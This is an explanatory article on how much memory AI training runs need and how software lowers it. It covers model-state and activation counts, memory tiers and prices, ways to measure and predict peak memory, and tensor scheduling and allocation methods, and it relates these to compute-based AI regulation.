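# Measuring effective compute when software reduces the memory that AI training needs

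## What a training run needs from its hardware

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, or weights, until its outputs fit a body of data. A network can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Training requires arithmetic, and memory to hold the numbers being used. Accelerators supply most of both. These are chips built for neural network arithmetic, usually data-centre versions of the graphics processing unit (GPU). Each accelerator has a fixed top speed and a fixed amount of memory, but the size of the model it can train also depends on software. Engineers have found many ways to fit the same training run into less memory.

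Governments have started to regulate AI partly through this hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why hardware appeals to them. A large run takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, so it is hard to hide. A seller can withhold a physical chip, whereas an algorithm is easy to copy. A few companies dominate the supply chain, and computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". Memory-saving software complicates the measurement, because an inspector can count chips, but what their owner can train with them also depends on the software. The paper lists algorithmic progress among the difficulties of regulating AI through hardware.

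### One training step

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, each consisting largely of matrices of weights. In each training step, the model processes a new batch of tokens, and the software measures how badly it predicted each next token and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. According to Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, one DeepSeek model was trained on 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, which works out to roughly 230,000 steps.

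In the forward pass, data moves through the layers in order. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights and passes the result to the next. At the end, the software computes the loss, a single number that measures the error. The weights are already in memory when the pass begins. Memory use then climbs quickly because the software also stores each layer's activations, which are intermediate results used in the next phase.

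The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse order and calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. To do this for one layer, the chip needs the layer's weights, its saved activations and the gradient from the layer above. The new gradients take up memory, but the software can free a layer's activations once it has calculated that layer's gradients.

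The weight update comes last. An optimizer, most often Adam, combines each gradient with two running averages it keeps for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares. The activations have been freed by this point, but the weights, all the gradients and both sets of averages must be available. The optimizer creates the averages at the end of the first step and keeps them for the rest of the run, so Hugging Face's memory recordings show higher minimum memory use from the second step onward.

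Memory must therefore hold two kinds of data, model state and activations. Model state (weights, gradients and optimizer values) grows with the number of parameters. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training large models on a single GPU, puts it at 840 gigabytes or more for a model with 70 billion parameters. Hugging Face counts an extra high-precision copy of the weights and gets 1,120 gigabytes. Activations grow with the amount of text in the batch and can be far larger. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, gives the example of a transformer with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 (the number of values that represent each token inside the model). Saving every activation for a batch of four million tokens would take about 84 terabytes. No single accelerator has close to that much memory, so engineers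 spread the batch over many chips, process it in smaller pieces, or discard activations and recalculate them.

### What can limit a run

A training run depends on three properties of its hardware: how many operations a chip performs per second, how much memory it has, and its bandwidth, which is how many bytes per second can move between memory and chip. If a training step needs more memory than is available at any moment, the step fails and the run stops. The relevant figure is therefore peak memory, the largest amount in use at any point in the step. A low operation rate or low bandwidth only slows the run, though it may make the run too slow to be practical.

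A training run also needs enough bandwidth to keep the chip supplied with data. The version of Nvidia's A100 accelerator that Yuan and colleagues tested has a peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second, and its link to the rest of the server carries 32 gigabytes per second in each direction. The chip could therefore perform nearly 10,000 operations in the time that one byte takes to arrive. If the software performs far fewer operations than that on each byte it fetches over the link, the chip sits idle most of the time.

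Matrix multiplication needs little memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic because it performs many operations on each number. When two square matrices double in side length, multiplying them takes eight times the arithmetic but involves only four times the data. *How To Scale Your Model* cites this as a large part of why designers favour architectures made of matrix multiplications. But accelerators' memory bandwidth is growing more slowly than their computing performance. Micron, which makes memory chips, told a conference in August 2026 that computing performance grows about threefold every two years and bandwidth less than twofold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026).

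Whether memory or the number of operations limits a training run depends on the job. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) finds that memory is often the main bottleneck in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. As models and datasets grow into the trillions of parameters and tokens, the number of operations becomes the tighter constraint. A technique that saves memory may therefore greatly expand what a university laboratory can do but matter much less to a company that already owns a hundred thousand accelerators.

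### The number of operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Readers who confuse the two can easily misread a regulation.

As a rule of thumb, the forward pass takes two operations per weight per token. When *t* tokens, each a list of *p* numbers, are multiplied by a weight matrix with *p* rows and *m* columns, the output has *t* × *m* entries. Each entry requires *p* multiplications and about as many additions, so the matrix's *pm* weights require about 2*tpm* operations.

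The backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size. One combines the saved inputs with the incoming gradient and yields the gradient of the weights. The other combines the incoming gradient with the weights and yields the gradient to pass down to the layer below. Each costs 2*tpm*, or four operations per weight per token together. Adding the forward pass and summing over all the matrices in the model gives

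training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. EleutherAI's *transformer math* sets the same quantity equal to the hardware's actual combined throughput multiplied by the duration of the run, which is how one gets from a model to a bill.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training run takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousand accelerators that each sustain 400 trillion FLOP/s would finish in about 182 days. Two thousand would finish the same computation in about 91 days if they lost no time to communication.

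The rule leaves out attention, the operation in which a transformer compares the tokens of a text with one another. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. For a typical design, How To Scale Your Model derives the ratio of attention computation to all other computation as the text's length in tokens divided by eight times the model's width. In a model with a width of 8,192, attention adds an eighth to the other computation for texts of 8,192 tokens and doubles the total for texts of 65,536 tokens.

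Mixture-of-experts models need a different correction. They contain many alternative blocks of weights, and each token passes through only a few of them, so *N* should be the number of parameters active for each token. Memory still has to hold the weights of every block, so such a model can need a lot of memory relative to the arithmetic it performs.

6*ND* counts only the operations that the mathematics requires. If the software discards activations and recalculates them, the chip performs more operations than 6*ND*. Hugging Face therefore distinguishes the operations a model needs from those the hardware executes.

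### The levels of memory

A server has several kinds of memory, and the fast kinds are small. The accelerator chip holds a small amount of static memory (SRAM). High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is in the same package as the chip, and is usually what people mean by "GPU memory" in a data centre. Host memory, which belongs to the server's ordinary processor, is slower, and disk is slower still. Yuan and colleagues compare Nvidia's H200, which connects to a conventional server, and its GH200, which packages a GPU with a processor and that processor's memory.

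| Level | Size | Bandwidth | Price per gigabyte in Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory | about 50–112 MB | about 80 TB/s | none given |
| HBM, H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | about $20 |
| HBM, GH200 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | about $20 |
| Host memory with an H200 | 2–4 TB | about 200 GB/s | about $5–12 |
| Host memory in a GH200 | 480 GB | 512 GB/s | about $6–8 |
| Disk (solid-state) | 10 TB or more | 5–14 GB/s | about $0.10 |

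The link between host and accelerator can have less bandwidth than the memory at either end. Yuan and colleagues list 128 GB/s for the H200's standard link and 900 GB/s for the GH200's special one. Their own H200 machine used an older generation of the standard link, for which they report an achievable rate of about 26 GB/s.

At two bytes each, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, which would nearly fill an H200's HBM and leave no room for gradients, optimizer values or activations. Reading all the weights once takes about 0.03 seconds from HBM, more than five seconds over the older link, and between 10 and 28 seconds from disk. Software that keeps data in the slower levels has to overlap these transfers with useful computation to avoid losing that time.

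The prices in the table are out of date. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) reports that the contract price of one 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the usual type of host memory, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. A 16-gigabit chip holds two gigabytes, so the price per gigabyte rose from about $4.35 to $24. TechRadar also reports that HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, is heading toward $4 per gigabit, or $32 per gigabyte. At those prices, HBM would cost about a third more than host memory. Yuan and colleagues describe host memory as roughly ten times cheaper than HBM, but even their own table implies a factor of only two to four.

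Other estimates of the gap differ, mostly because they date from different times. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, put the price of HBM3e, the generation in the H200, at more than four times that of DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025. Tom's Hardware still gave a factor of five in August 2026, but that is hard to reconcile with TrendForce (2026), which found that manufacturers had earned more per wafer from server DDR5 than from HBM since the first quarter of that year. HBM takes about three times as much wafer for the same capacity, so its price per gigabyte was probably no more than about three times that of DDR5 by then. TrendForce attributes DDR5's higher revenue per wafer to suppliers fixing HBM prices annually while other memory prices change every quarter.

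Host memory for training models is no longer cheap. The memory chips for a server with 1.5 terabytes, the amount in Yuan and colleagues' H200 machine, would have cost about $6,500 at the October 2025 price and $36,000 eleven months later. TrendForce (2026) expects server memory prices to keep rising through the second half of 2027. Host memory still has an advantage in size, since a server can take terabytes of it, while the amount of HBM is fixed when the accelerator is made.

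### What "capacity" means

Arguments about software and hardware limits go wrong when people use one word for three different quantities. Hardware capacity is the rated operations per second, memory size and bandwidth of a chip or cluster. Effective capacity is what that hardware can train in a given time with given software. Effective compute is the training compute that a reference method would need to match the performance of the resulting model.

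Yuan and colleagues' experiments show that software can raise effective capacity while hardware capacity stays the same and effective compute barely changes. On an A100 with 80 gigabytes of HBM, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 10 trillion FLOP/s with ZeRO-3 Offload, an older program that also moves data to host memory. MegaTrain reached 122 trillion on the same machine, raising effective capacity about twelvefold. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the older program ran out of memory and MegaTrain ran at 114 trillion, so effective capacity rose from zero. MegaTrain trained the 14-billion-parameter model faster, but effective compute was nearly the same. In their accuracy comparison, the model scored 92.52% on held-out mathematics problems after training with MegaTrain and 92.41% with the older program.

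The size of the gain depends heavily on the machine and on the program chosen for comparison. On a GH200, MegaTrain trained a 14-billion-parameter model 1.84 times as fast as ZeRO-3 Offload. A model that fits in memory may still take too long to train from scratch. MegaTrain sustained about 250 trillion FLOP/s on a GH200 with a 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, one chip would need about 800 years to complete the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP run in the example above. Yuan and colleagues intend MegaTrain for fine-tuning, which takes far less compute.

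New software that lets a chip train a larger model doesn't change the chip's specifications, but it may greatly increase what the owner can do with it. This raises the question of whether a regulator's measure of the chip's capacity should change too. Rules on AI hardware and training use one of three measures: the total operations in a training run, the combined throughput of a cluster of chips, or the specifications of a single chip. The first describes a particular model, while the other two describe equipment that can be used for many purposes.

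## Counting the memory a training run needs

To work out what a chip or cluster can train, engineers must first know how much memory the run needs. They can estimate the memory for the model state and the activations in advance from the model's dimensions and the length of the text. The software also needs temporary workspace, and some memory is lost in gaps too small to use. The sizes of both depend on details of the software, so engineers mostly measure them.

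### Model state

Developers train most large models in mixed precision. The forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each and let the chip use its fastest arithmetic units. The optimizer keeps its running averages as 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each. With the Adam optimizer, the count looks like this:

| Item | Bytes per parameter | Model with 70 billion parameters |
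|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Average of past gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Average of their squares, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| **Subtotal** | **12** | **840 GB** |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| **Total** | **16** | **1,120 GB** |

Yuan and colleagues count 12 bytes, which they call a minimum. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) and *10CACHE* (Afroz, Khan and colleagues, 2025) count 16. The extra 4 bytes hold a 32-bit master copy of each weight, which protects small updates from rounding. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that Yuan and colleagues use, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. An update that should move a weight from 1 to 1.001 therefore rounds to no change, and a thousand such updates in a row would leave the weight at 1. In the 32-bit copy, the small changes add up until they are large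 enough to change the 16-bit weight.

Both counts are correct for the software they describe, but the difference can determine whether a run fits in memory. Yuan and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on a machine with 1.5 terabytes of host memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, the model state takes 1,440 GB, which just fits. At 16 bytes it would take 1,920 GB, which would not. Some software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the gradients, which raises the count to 20 bytes per parameter, or 1,400 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model. Afroz and colleagues mention this copy but leave it out of their itemised count.

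A model state of 840 GB needs at least 11 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. One of 1,120 GB fills exactly 14, leaving no room for activations. Both counts assume that the software splits the model state evenly across the accelerators, without duplication. In the simplest form of parallel training, every accelerator holds a full copy of the model state, so a 70-billion-parameter model doesn't fit no matter how many accelerators there are.

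### Activations

To limit how many activations are in memory together, engineers usually divide a batch into microbatches and add up their gradients. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, went through a transformer layer operation by operation and added up what the backward pass needs:

activation memory per layer ≈ *sbh* × (34 + 5*as*/*h*) bytes

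Here *s* is the number of tokens in a sequence, *b* the number of sequences in a microbatch, *h* the model's width and *a* the number of attention heads. The heads run the attention operation in parallel, and each calculates its own score for every pair of tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers, called queries and keys. A function called softmax turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and the head uses these to mix a third list, the values. The layer then passes the result through a feed-forward block, which widens each token's list to 4*h* numbers and narrows it again.

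| Part of the layer | What the software saves | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Shared input for queries, keys and values | 2*sbh* |
| | Queries and keys | 4*sbh* |
| | Values | 2*sbh* |
| | Softmax output | 2*as*²*b* |
| | Dropout mask for the softmax output | *as*²*b* |
| | Softmax output after dropout | 2*as*²*b* |
| | Input to the final matrix | 2*sbh* |
| | Dropout mask for the block's output | *sbh* |
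| Feed-forward block | Inputs to its two matrices | 10*sbh* |
| | Input to the non-linear function between them | 8*sbh* |
| | Dropout mask | *sbh* |
| Two normalisation steps | Inputs | 4*sbh* |

Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, and the mask records which ones. Masks take one byte per value, and everything else takes two. The entries that are multiples of *sbh* add up to 34*sbh*, and the others add up to 5*as*²*b*, which equals *sbh* × 5*as*/*h*.

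GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and 96 heads. For one sequence of 2,048 tokens, *sbh* is about 25.2 million and 5*as*/*h* is 80. Each layer therefore stores 25.2 million × (34 + 80) bytes, or 2.87 GB, and the whole model stores about 275 GB. Attention scores take up about 193 GB of this, because each head computes 2,048 × 2,048 scores, which makes 403 million per layer across the 96 heads, and each score takes five bytes in each of the 96 layers. The other activations take about 82 GB.

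Most current training software never stores those 193 GB. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, computes the attention scores in small blocks in on-chip memory and never writes the full table to HBM. It saves a summary number for each head and token and recalculates the scores during the backward pass. Later versions of FlashAttention and similar fused attention programs do the same, so the formula shrinks to about 34*sbh* for runs that use them. Korthikanti and colleagues got the same saving by discarding and recalculating only this part of the layer, which added 2.7 percent to GPT-3's operations.

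The saving grows with the length of the text, because the memory for the scores grows with the square of that length. At 8,192 tokens per sequence, the same model would need about 3.4 terabytes with the scores and 329 GB without them. An estimate that includes the scores can therefore be about ten times too high for a run that uses modern software.

Other estimates differ from the 34 because they count different results and assume different layer designs. *How To Scale Your Model*'s example of 84 terabytes for four million tokens works out to 40 bytes per token, layer and unit of width. Rajbhandari and colleagues put the activations of GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, at about 60 GB for 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, which works out to 24 bytes with the model's 48 layers and width of 1,600. Korthikanti and colleagues assume dropout, which many developers no longer use in large models.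 Without it, the three masks disappear and the softmax output needs to be in memory only once, so the formula becomes *sbh* × (32 + 2*as*/*h*). The GPT-3 example then falls from 275 GB to 155 GB even if the software stores the scores.

The formula also leaves out the input and output ends of the model. Korthikanti and colleagues say these add less than 0.01 percent for a model with 22 billion parameters. Their own expression gives about 0.6 percent, which is still small enough to ignore.

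A 70-billion-parameter model might have 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the dimensions of the 72-billion-parameter model in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. The activations for one sequence of 4,096 tokens then take about 91 GB, excluding attention scores. Adding this to the 1,120 GB of model state gives 1,211 GB, which raises the minimum from 14 accelerators to 16.

That sum is a little too high for some runs, because its parts don't all have to be in memory at once. If the software clears the old gradients before each forward pass, there are no gradients in memory when the activations peak. During the backward pass, 140 GB of gradients gradually replace 91 GB of activations, so the total never exceeds 1,120 GB. But if the software adds up gradients over several microbatches, the gradients from earlier microbatches are still in memory when the next one's activations peak, and the run needs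 the full 1,211 GB.

### Workspace and fragmentation

Many operations need temporary memory, or workspace, for intermediate results. When several accelerators average their gradients, for example, the software often copies the gradients into one long buffer, because large transfers use the connection more efficiently. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that such a buffer, with 32-bit values, takes 6 GB for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 70 billion parameters it would take 280 GB, so software for large models limits the buffer's size and sends the gradients in parts. Yuan and colleagues consider workspace hard to bound and treat it as a constant.

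Fragmentation can make free memory unusable. A training program constantly creates and frees tensors of different sizes, which leaves the free memory scattered between the tensors still in use. Each tensor needs one continuous stretch of memory, so a new one may not fit even when enough memory is free in total. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw very large models run out of memory while more than 30 percent of it was free.

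NVIDIA's *Memory Tuning*, a guide for users of its training software, reports a more recent case in which engineers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 70B on 32 H100 accelerators with 80 GB each. The run failed although its memory use peaked at only 58.8 GB per accelerator. After the engineers changed one setting of the program that allocates memory, the same run used about 59 GB and finished at the same speed. If the 70-billion-parameter run described earlier also failed at 58.8 GB per accelerator, it would need 21 accelerators instead of 16.

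### Measuring the peak

PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks, can report two peaks in memory use, one for allocated memory and one for reserved memory. Allocated memory is what the tensors occupy. Reserved memory is everything PyTorch has taken from the accelerator, including blocks that it has freed internally and keeps for reuse. *A guide to PyTorch’s CUDA Caching Allocator* (2022) explains that PyTorch keeps these blocks because returning them to the accelerator forces the processor and the accelerator to wait for each other, which slows training.

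Reserved memory can be much larger than allocated memory, and it depends on the order in which the program allocates and frees memory. In a small example from *xMem* (Shi, Pezaros and Elkhatib, 2025), the same tensors need either 118 or 196 megabytes of reserved memory, depending only on when the program frees one block. PyTorch also rounds requests up, and may take two megabytes from the accelerator for a one-megabyte tensor.

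Peak allocated memory can be lower than what the run needs because it leaves out gaps and cached blocks. Peak reserved memory can be too high, since PyTorch releases cached blocks before it reports a failure. Readings of the accelerator's total use, such as those Shi and colleagues took every millisecond, also include memory that the framework needs for itself. The most direct test is to limit the memory and run the job again. Shi and colleagues checked their predictions this way, giving each job only the predicted amount plus what the framework and the device already used, and watching whether it failed.

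When a run fails or uses more memory than expected, an engineer can take a snapshot of the allocator, which lists the memory blocks and shows which are in use. The engineer also has to choose the right steps to measure. By default, PyTorch reports the highest value since the program started, and its documentation page *torch.cuda.memory.max_memory_reserved* explains how to reset the counter before each step. Adam creates its running averages only at the end of the first step, so measuring that step alone usually gives too low a value. Shi and colleagues profile three steps for this reason.

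### Predicting the peak before a run

An estimate based only on a model's dimensions leaves out the memory that the allocator reserves. Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management*, point out that two common tools, PyTorch's FakeTensor and the estimator in the DeepSpeed training library, omit these reserves, and that DeepSpeed's estimator also omits activations. The team instead trained neural networks to predict memory use. These predicted the correct range for 82 to 87 percent of transformers and image-processing networks similar to those in their training data, but were less accurate on real models such as BERT.

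Shi and colleagues' program, xMem, estimates how much memory a training job needs by running its first three steps on an ordinary processor and recording when the job creates and frees each block of memory. It then adjusts the timing to match an accelerator and replays the record through a simulation of PyTorch's allocator. Each estimate takes 26 seconds on average. Over thousands of runs, mostly with models of up to a billion parameters, the median error was about 4 percent. For three larger models, the error ranged from 1.0 percent (for a model with 1.5 billion parameters) to 9.0 percent (for one with 3 billion). An older method, which analyses the model without running it, had errors of 37 to 52 percent on the same three models.

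An estimate with a small median error can still be unsafe to use as a memory limit, because a run will fail if its limit is even 2 percent too low. In Shi and colleagues' main experiment, 7 of the 22 models failed the test more than a fifth of the time when limited to the predicted amount of memory. xMem also works only for training on a single accelerator.

The memory model in *SlimPack* (2025), a system for training on texts of different lengths, covers several accelerators. For Llama 13B on 16 of them, its average error was 1.6 percent, and every prediction was too low, probably because the model left out communication buffers. The comparison used allocated memory, so it doesn't show how well the model would predict a failure caused by fragmentation.

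*A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (Xi, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes PrismLLM, a system that runs the real training program on a few accelerators and imitates the messages that the rest of the cluster would send. It can imitate a cluster of 8,192 accelerators with fewer than 1 percent of that number, and its reported error in peak memory is less than 0.01 percent. This accuracy is unsurprising, since the memory requests come from the real program. But the approach requires the developer's code and some of the same hardware, which an outside inspector may not have.

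Engineers leave a margin for these errors. *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (2024) marks a configuration green only if its predicted use is at most 80 percent of the accelerator's memory. NVIDIA's run failed at 74 percent, so even that margin may be too small when fragmentation is severe.

### Common mistakes

Peak memory use determines whether a training run fits on an accelerator, but people sometimes use the average instead. Suppose an accelerator holds 40 GB of model state, and in each step activations climb steadily to 35 GB and fall steadily back to zero. Average use is about 58 GB and the peak is 75 GB. On a monitoring chart that averages over a minute, the run would appear to fit on a 64 GB accelerator, but it would fail there in the first step.

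Another mistake is to take a figure for one accelerator as the total for the cluster. NVIDIA's 58.8 GB is for one of 32 H100s, which together may have used up to 1,880 GB. Rajbhandari and colleagues' claim that a trillion-parameter model needs 16 GB per accelerator likewise assumes that 1,024 accelerators share 16 terabytes of model state.

Dividing total memory by the number of accelerators can also mislead, because the load is often uneven. If each group of accelerators holds some of the model's layers, the first group must keep activations for several microbatches while it waits for the other groups to finish. Korthikanti and colleagues show that with a common schedule, the first group stores as many activations as if it held every layer for one microbatch, however many groups there are. A run fails when any one accelerator runs out of memory, so *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues,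 2026), a benchmark for programs that simulate training, defines a configuration's peak memory as the highest peak on any device.

Confusion over units causes smaller errors. Afroz and colleagues write that the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model take about 326 GB at 16 bits. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take 350 billion bytes, which is 350 GB or 326 gibibytes (units of 2^30 bytes). A gibibyte is 7 percent larger than a gigabyte, and that can change the number of accelerators a run needs. For example, 840 GB needs 11 accelerators with 80 GB each, but only ten if they have 80 gibibytes each. The 326 GB figure also covers only the weights, while training that model with Adam takes 2,800 GB of model state at 16 bytes per parameter.

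The largest errors come from confusing active parameters with total parameters in mixture-of-experts models. Every block's weights have gradients and optimizer values, so all of them count towards model state. At 12 bytes per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters, a tenth of them active for each token, needs 1,440 GB for model state, or 18 accelerators of 80 GB. Counting only the active parameters would give 144 GB and wrongly suggest that two accelerators were enough. Estimating training compute from the total instead of the active parameters would overstate it about tenfold.

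## Planning when tensors are kept and where they are stored

Each training step produces thousands of tensors, which are arrays of numbers that one operation creates and later operations read. Software can lower peak memory by freeing each tensor promptly, running operations in an order that keeps fewer large tensors in memory at once, and choosing addresses that leave no unusable gaps. These techniques don't change the calculation, so they need no extra arithmetic and don't reduce the model's accuracy.

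### Reusing memory after a tensor's last use

A tensor's lifetime runs from its creation to its last use. Two tensors can occupy the same address if their lifetimes don't overlap. Compilers have long used liveness analysis to find these lifetimes, and *SuperNeurons* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2018) applied a version of it to training on GPUs. The program lists the tensors in memory before and after each layer runs, and frees any that no remaining layer uses.

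Suppose a network has *N* layers, and each layer produces *m* bytes in the forward pass and *m* bytes in the backward pass. If every result has its own memory, a training step needs 2*Nm* bytes. The forward results must stay in memory until the backward pass uses them, but each backward result can be freed as soon as the next layer down has used it. Memory use then peaks at (*N* + 1)*m* bytes, at the start of the backward pass. This is 45 percent less for a network with 10 layers, and the reduction approaches 50 percent as the network gets deeper.

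Real layers differ in size, so the saving varies. On AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, Wang and colleagues measured a fall in peak memory from 2,189 MB to 1,489 MB, or about 32 percent. The number of tensors in memory fell from 36 to at most 17 at once. Memory use didn't peak at the step with the most tensors, because a few large tensors took up more space than many small ones.

Creating and freeing tensors this often takes time. Requesting memory from the GPU and returning it took up 36 percent of the training time for ResNet-50, another image network. The team therefore reserved one large pool at the start and assigned blocks from it, which made training 1.12 to 1.77 times as fast, depending on the network. PyTorch keeps freed blocks to avoid the same delay.

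The 32 percent saving is relative to software that never reuses memory during a step. TensorFlow and MXNet, two other training frameworks, already freed dead tensors in 2018, and PyTorch does so too. Estimates of what new software could save should therefore include liveness analysis in the baseline and not add its saving to the figures below, most of which are measured against ordinary PyTorch.

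Comparing lifetimes becomes harder when an accelerator runs several sequences of operations, called streams, at once. *Safe Optimized Static Memory Allocation for Parallel Deep Learning* (Lamprou, Zhang and colleagues) gives an example with eight numbered operations. Operation 3 is the last to read one tensor, and operation 4 creates another. If the operations run in order, the two tensors can share an address. But if operations 3 and 4 belong to different streams, operation 4 may run first and overwrite data that operation 3 still needs.

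Two tensors can safely share memory only if every operation that reads one of them must finish before the operation that creates the other can start, regardless of the streams' timing. This rule allows fewer pairs to share memory, but in Lamprou and colleagues' tests, memory use stayed close to the minimum for running the operations one at a time.

### Changing the order of operations

Liveness analysis takes the order of operations as given, but a different order may have a lower peak. Steiner, Elhoushi and colleagues (2023), in *MODeL*, illustrate this with four operations:

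- *v1* reads *e1* (10 MB) and creates *e2* (10 MB) and *e3* (20 MB).
- *v2* reads *e2* and creates *e4* (30 MB).
- *v3* reads *e3* and creates *e5* (5 MB).
- *v4* reads *e4* and *e5* and creates *e6* (10 MB).

Operation *v1* has to come first and *v4* last, but *v2* and *v3* can run in either order. While an operation runs, memory must hold its inputs, its outputs and any other tensor that a later operation will read.

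| Step | *v2* before *v3* | Memory | *v3* before *v2* | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *v1*: *e1*, *e2*, *e3* | 40 MB | *v1*: *e1*, *e2*, *e3* | 40 MB |
| 2 | *v2*: *e2*, *e3*, *e4* | **60 MB** | *v3*: *e2*, *e3*, *e5* | 35 MB |
| 3 | *v3*: *e3*, *e4*, *e5* | 55 MB | *v2*: *e2*, *e4*, *e5* | **45 MB** |
| 4 | *v4*: *e4*, *e5*, *e6* | 45 MB | *v4*: *e4*, *e5*, *e6* | **45 MB** |

Running *v3* first lowers the peak from 60 to 45 MB, because *v3* replaces a 20 MB tensor with a 5 MB one before the 30 MB tensor appears. An earlier version of the paper, *OLLA* (Steiner, Elhoushi and colleagues, 2022), gives the same example with the same two peaks.

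PyTorch normally runs operations in the order the programmer wrote them. TensorFlow, as Steiner and colleagues describe it, runs them as their inputs become ready. Neither method takes memory into account.

### Choosing addresses

Even the best order can waste memory if the tensors are stored in the wrong places. Suppose an accelerator has 100 MB free. A program creates tensor A (20 MB) and tensor B (40 MB), frees A, and then creates C and D (30 MB each) while B is still in use. B, C and D total exactly 100 MB, so they should fit.

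| Tensor | Greedy allocator | Planned addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A, 20 MB | 0–20 | 0–20 |
| B, 40 MB | 20–60 | 30–70 |
| C, 30 MB, after A is gone | 60–90 | 0–30 |
| D, 30 MB | does not fit | 70–100 |

A greedy allocator puts each tensor in the first free stretch that is large enough, regardless of which tensors come later. It places B directly after A, so freeing A leaves a 20 MB gap, which is too small for C. When D needs space, 30 MB is free, but it is split into pieces of 20 and 10 MB. The planned layout initially leaves 10 MB empty between A and B, so C fits below B once A is freed.

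An ordinary allocator can't plan in advance where to store tensors because it receives requests one at a time. But a training run usually repeats the same operations with tensors of the same sizes in every step, so software can work out the addresses once, before the run starts, and use them throughout.

### MODeL's integer linear program

MODeL chooses the order of operations and the memory addresses of tensors together. It describes the problem as an integer linear program, which means finding whole numbers that minimise a quantity while satisfying a list of linear conditions. General-purpose programs called solvers can then search for the best answer.

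For each tensor *e* and step *s*, there are two unknowns that can be 0 or 1. *C*(*e*,*s*) is 1 if step *s* creates the tensor, and *P*(*e*,*s*) is 1 if the tensor stays in memory from an earlier step. If both are 0, the tensor isn't in memory. Five conditions ensure that the answer describes an order that could really run:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *C*(*e*,*s*) + *P*(*e*,*s*) ≤ 1 | A step can't both create a tensor and keep an existing copy |
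| *P*(*e*,*s*) ≤ *P*(*e*,*s*−1) + *C*(*e*,*s*−1) | A tensor can stay only if it was in memory one step earlier |
| The sum of *C*(*e*,*s*) over all steps = 1 | Exactly one step creates each tensor |
| *C*(*e*,*s*) ≤ *P*(*f*,*s*) for every input *f* | An operation can run only if all its inputs are in memory |
| *C*(*e*,*s*) = *C*(*f*,*s*) if one operation creates both | An operation creates all its outputs together |

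In the better order of the example above, *e4* has *C* = 1 at step 3 and *P* = 1 at step 4. Under the third condition, the program can create each tensor only once, so it cannot use recomputation.

Each tensor also has a size *S*(*e*) and an unknown starting address *A*(*e*). For each pair of tensors *i* and *j*, two more unknowns, *a* and *b*, record which lies lower in memory. At least one of them can be 1 only if the tensors are in the right places:

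*A*(*i*) + *S*(*i*) ≤ *A*(*j*) + (1 − *a*) × *M*

*A*(*j*) + *S*(*j*) ≤ *A*(*i*) + (1 − *b*) × *M*

*M* is the combined size of all tensors. If *a* is 1, the first condition requires *i* to end before *j* begins. If *a* is 0, the right-hand side is so large that the condition is always true. The second condition uses *b* in the same way to place *j* below *i*. A further rule forces either *a* or *b* to be 1 whenever both tensors are in memory in the same step, so tensors can share addresses only if their lifetimes don't overlap.

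The last condition is *A*(*e*) + *S*(*e*) ≤ *peak* for every tensor. The solver looks for the order and addresses that minimize *peak*. The training program then reserves one block of that size and puts each tensor at its planned address.

### Why the problem is hard

Nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer to either half of the problem in a reasonable time as the problem grows. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of operations, and twenty operations that don't depend on one another can run in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. Always running the operation that looks best at the moment doesn't solve this, because a step that saves memory now may force a larger tensor into memory later.

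Placing tensors in memory is like packing rectangles, where each tensor's width is its lifetime and its height is its size. The order of operations fixes a rectangle's horizontal position, so the software can only choose its vertical position, which is its memory address. Moving one rectangle changes the gaps available to others.

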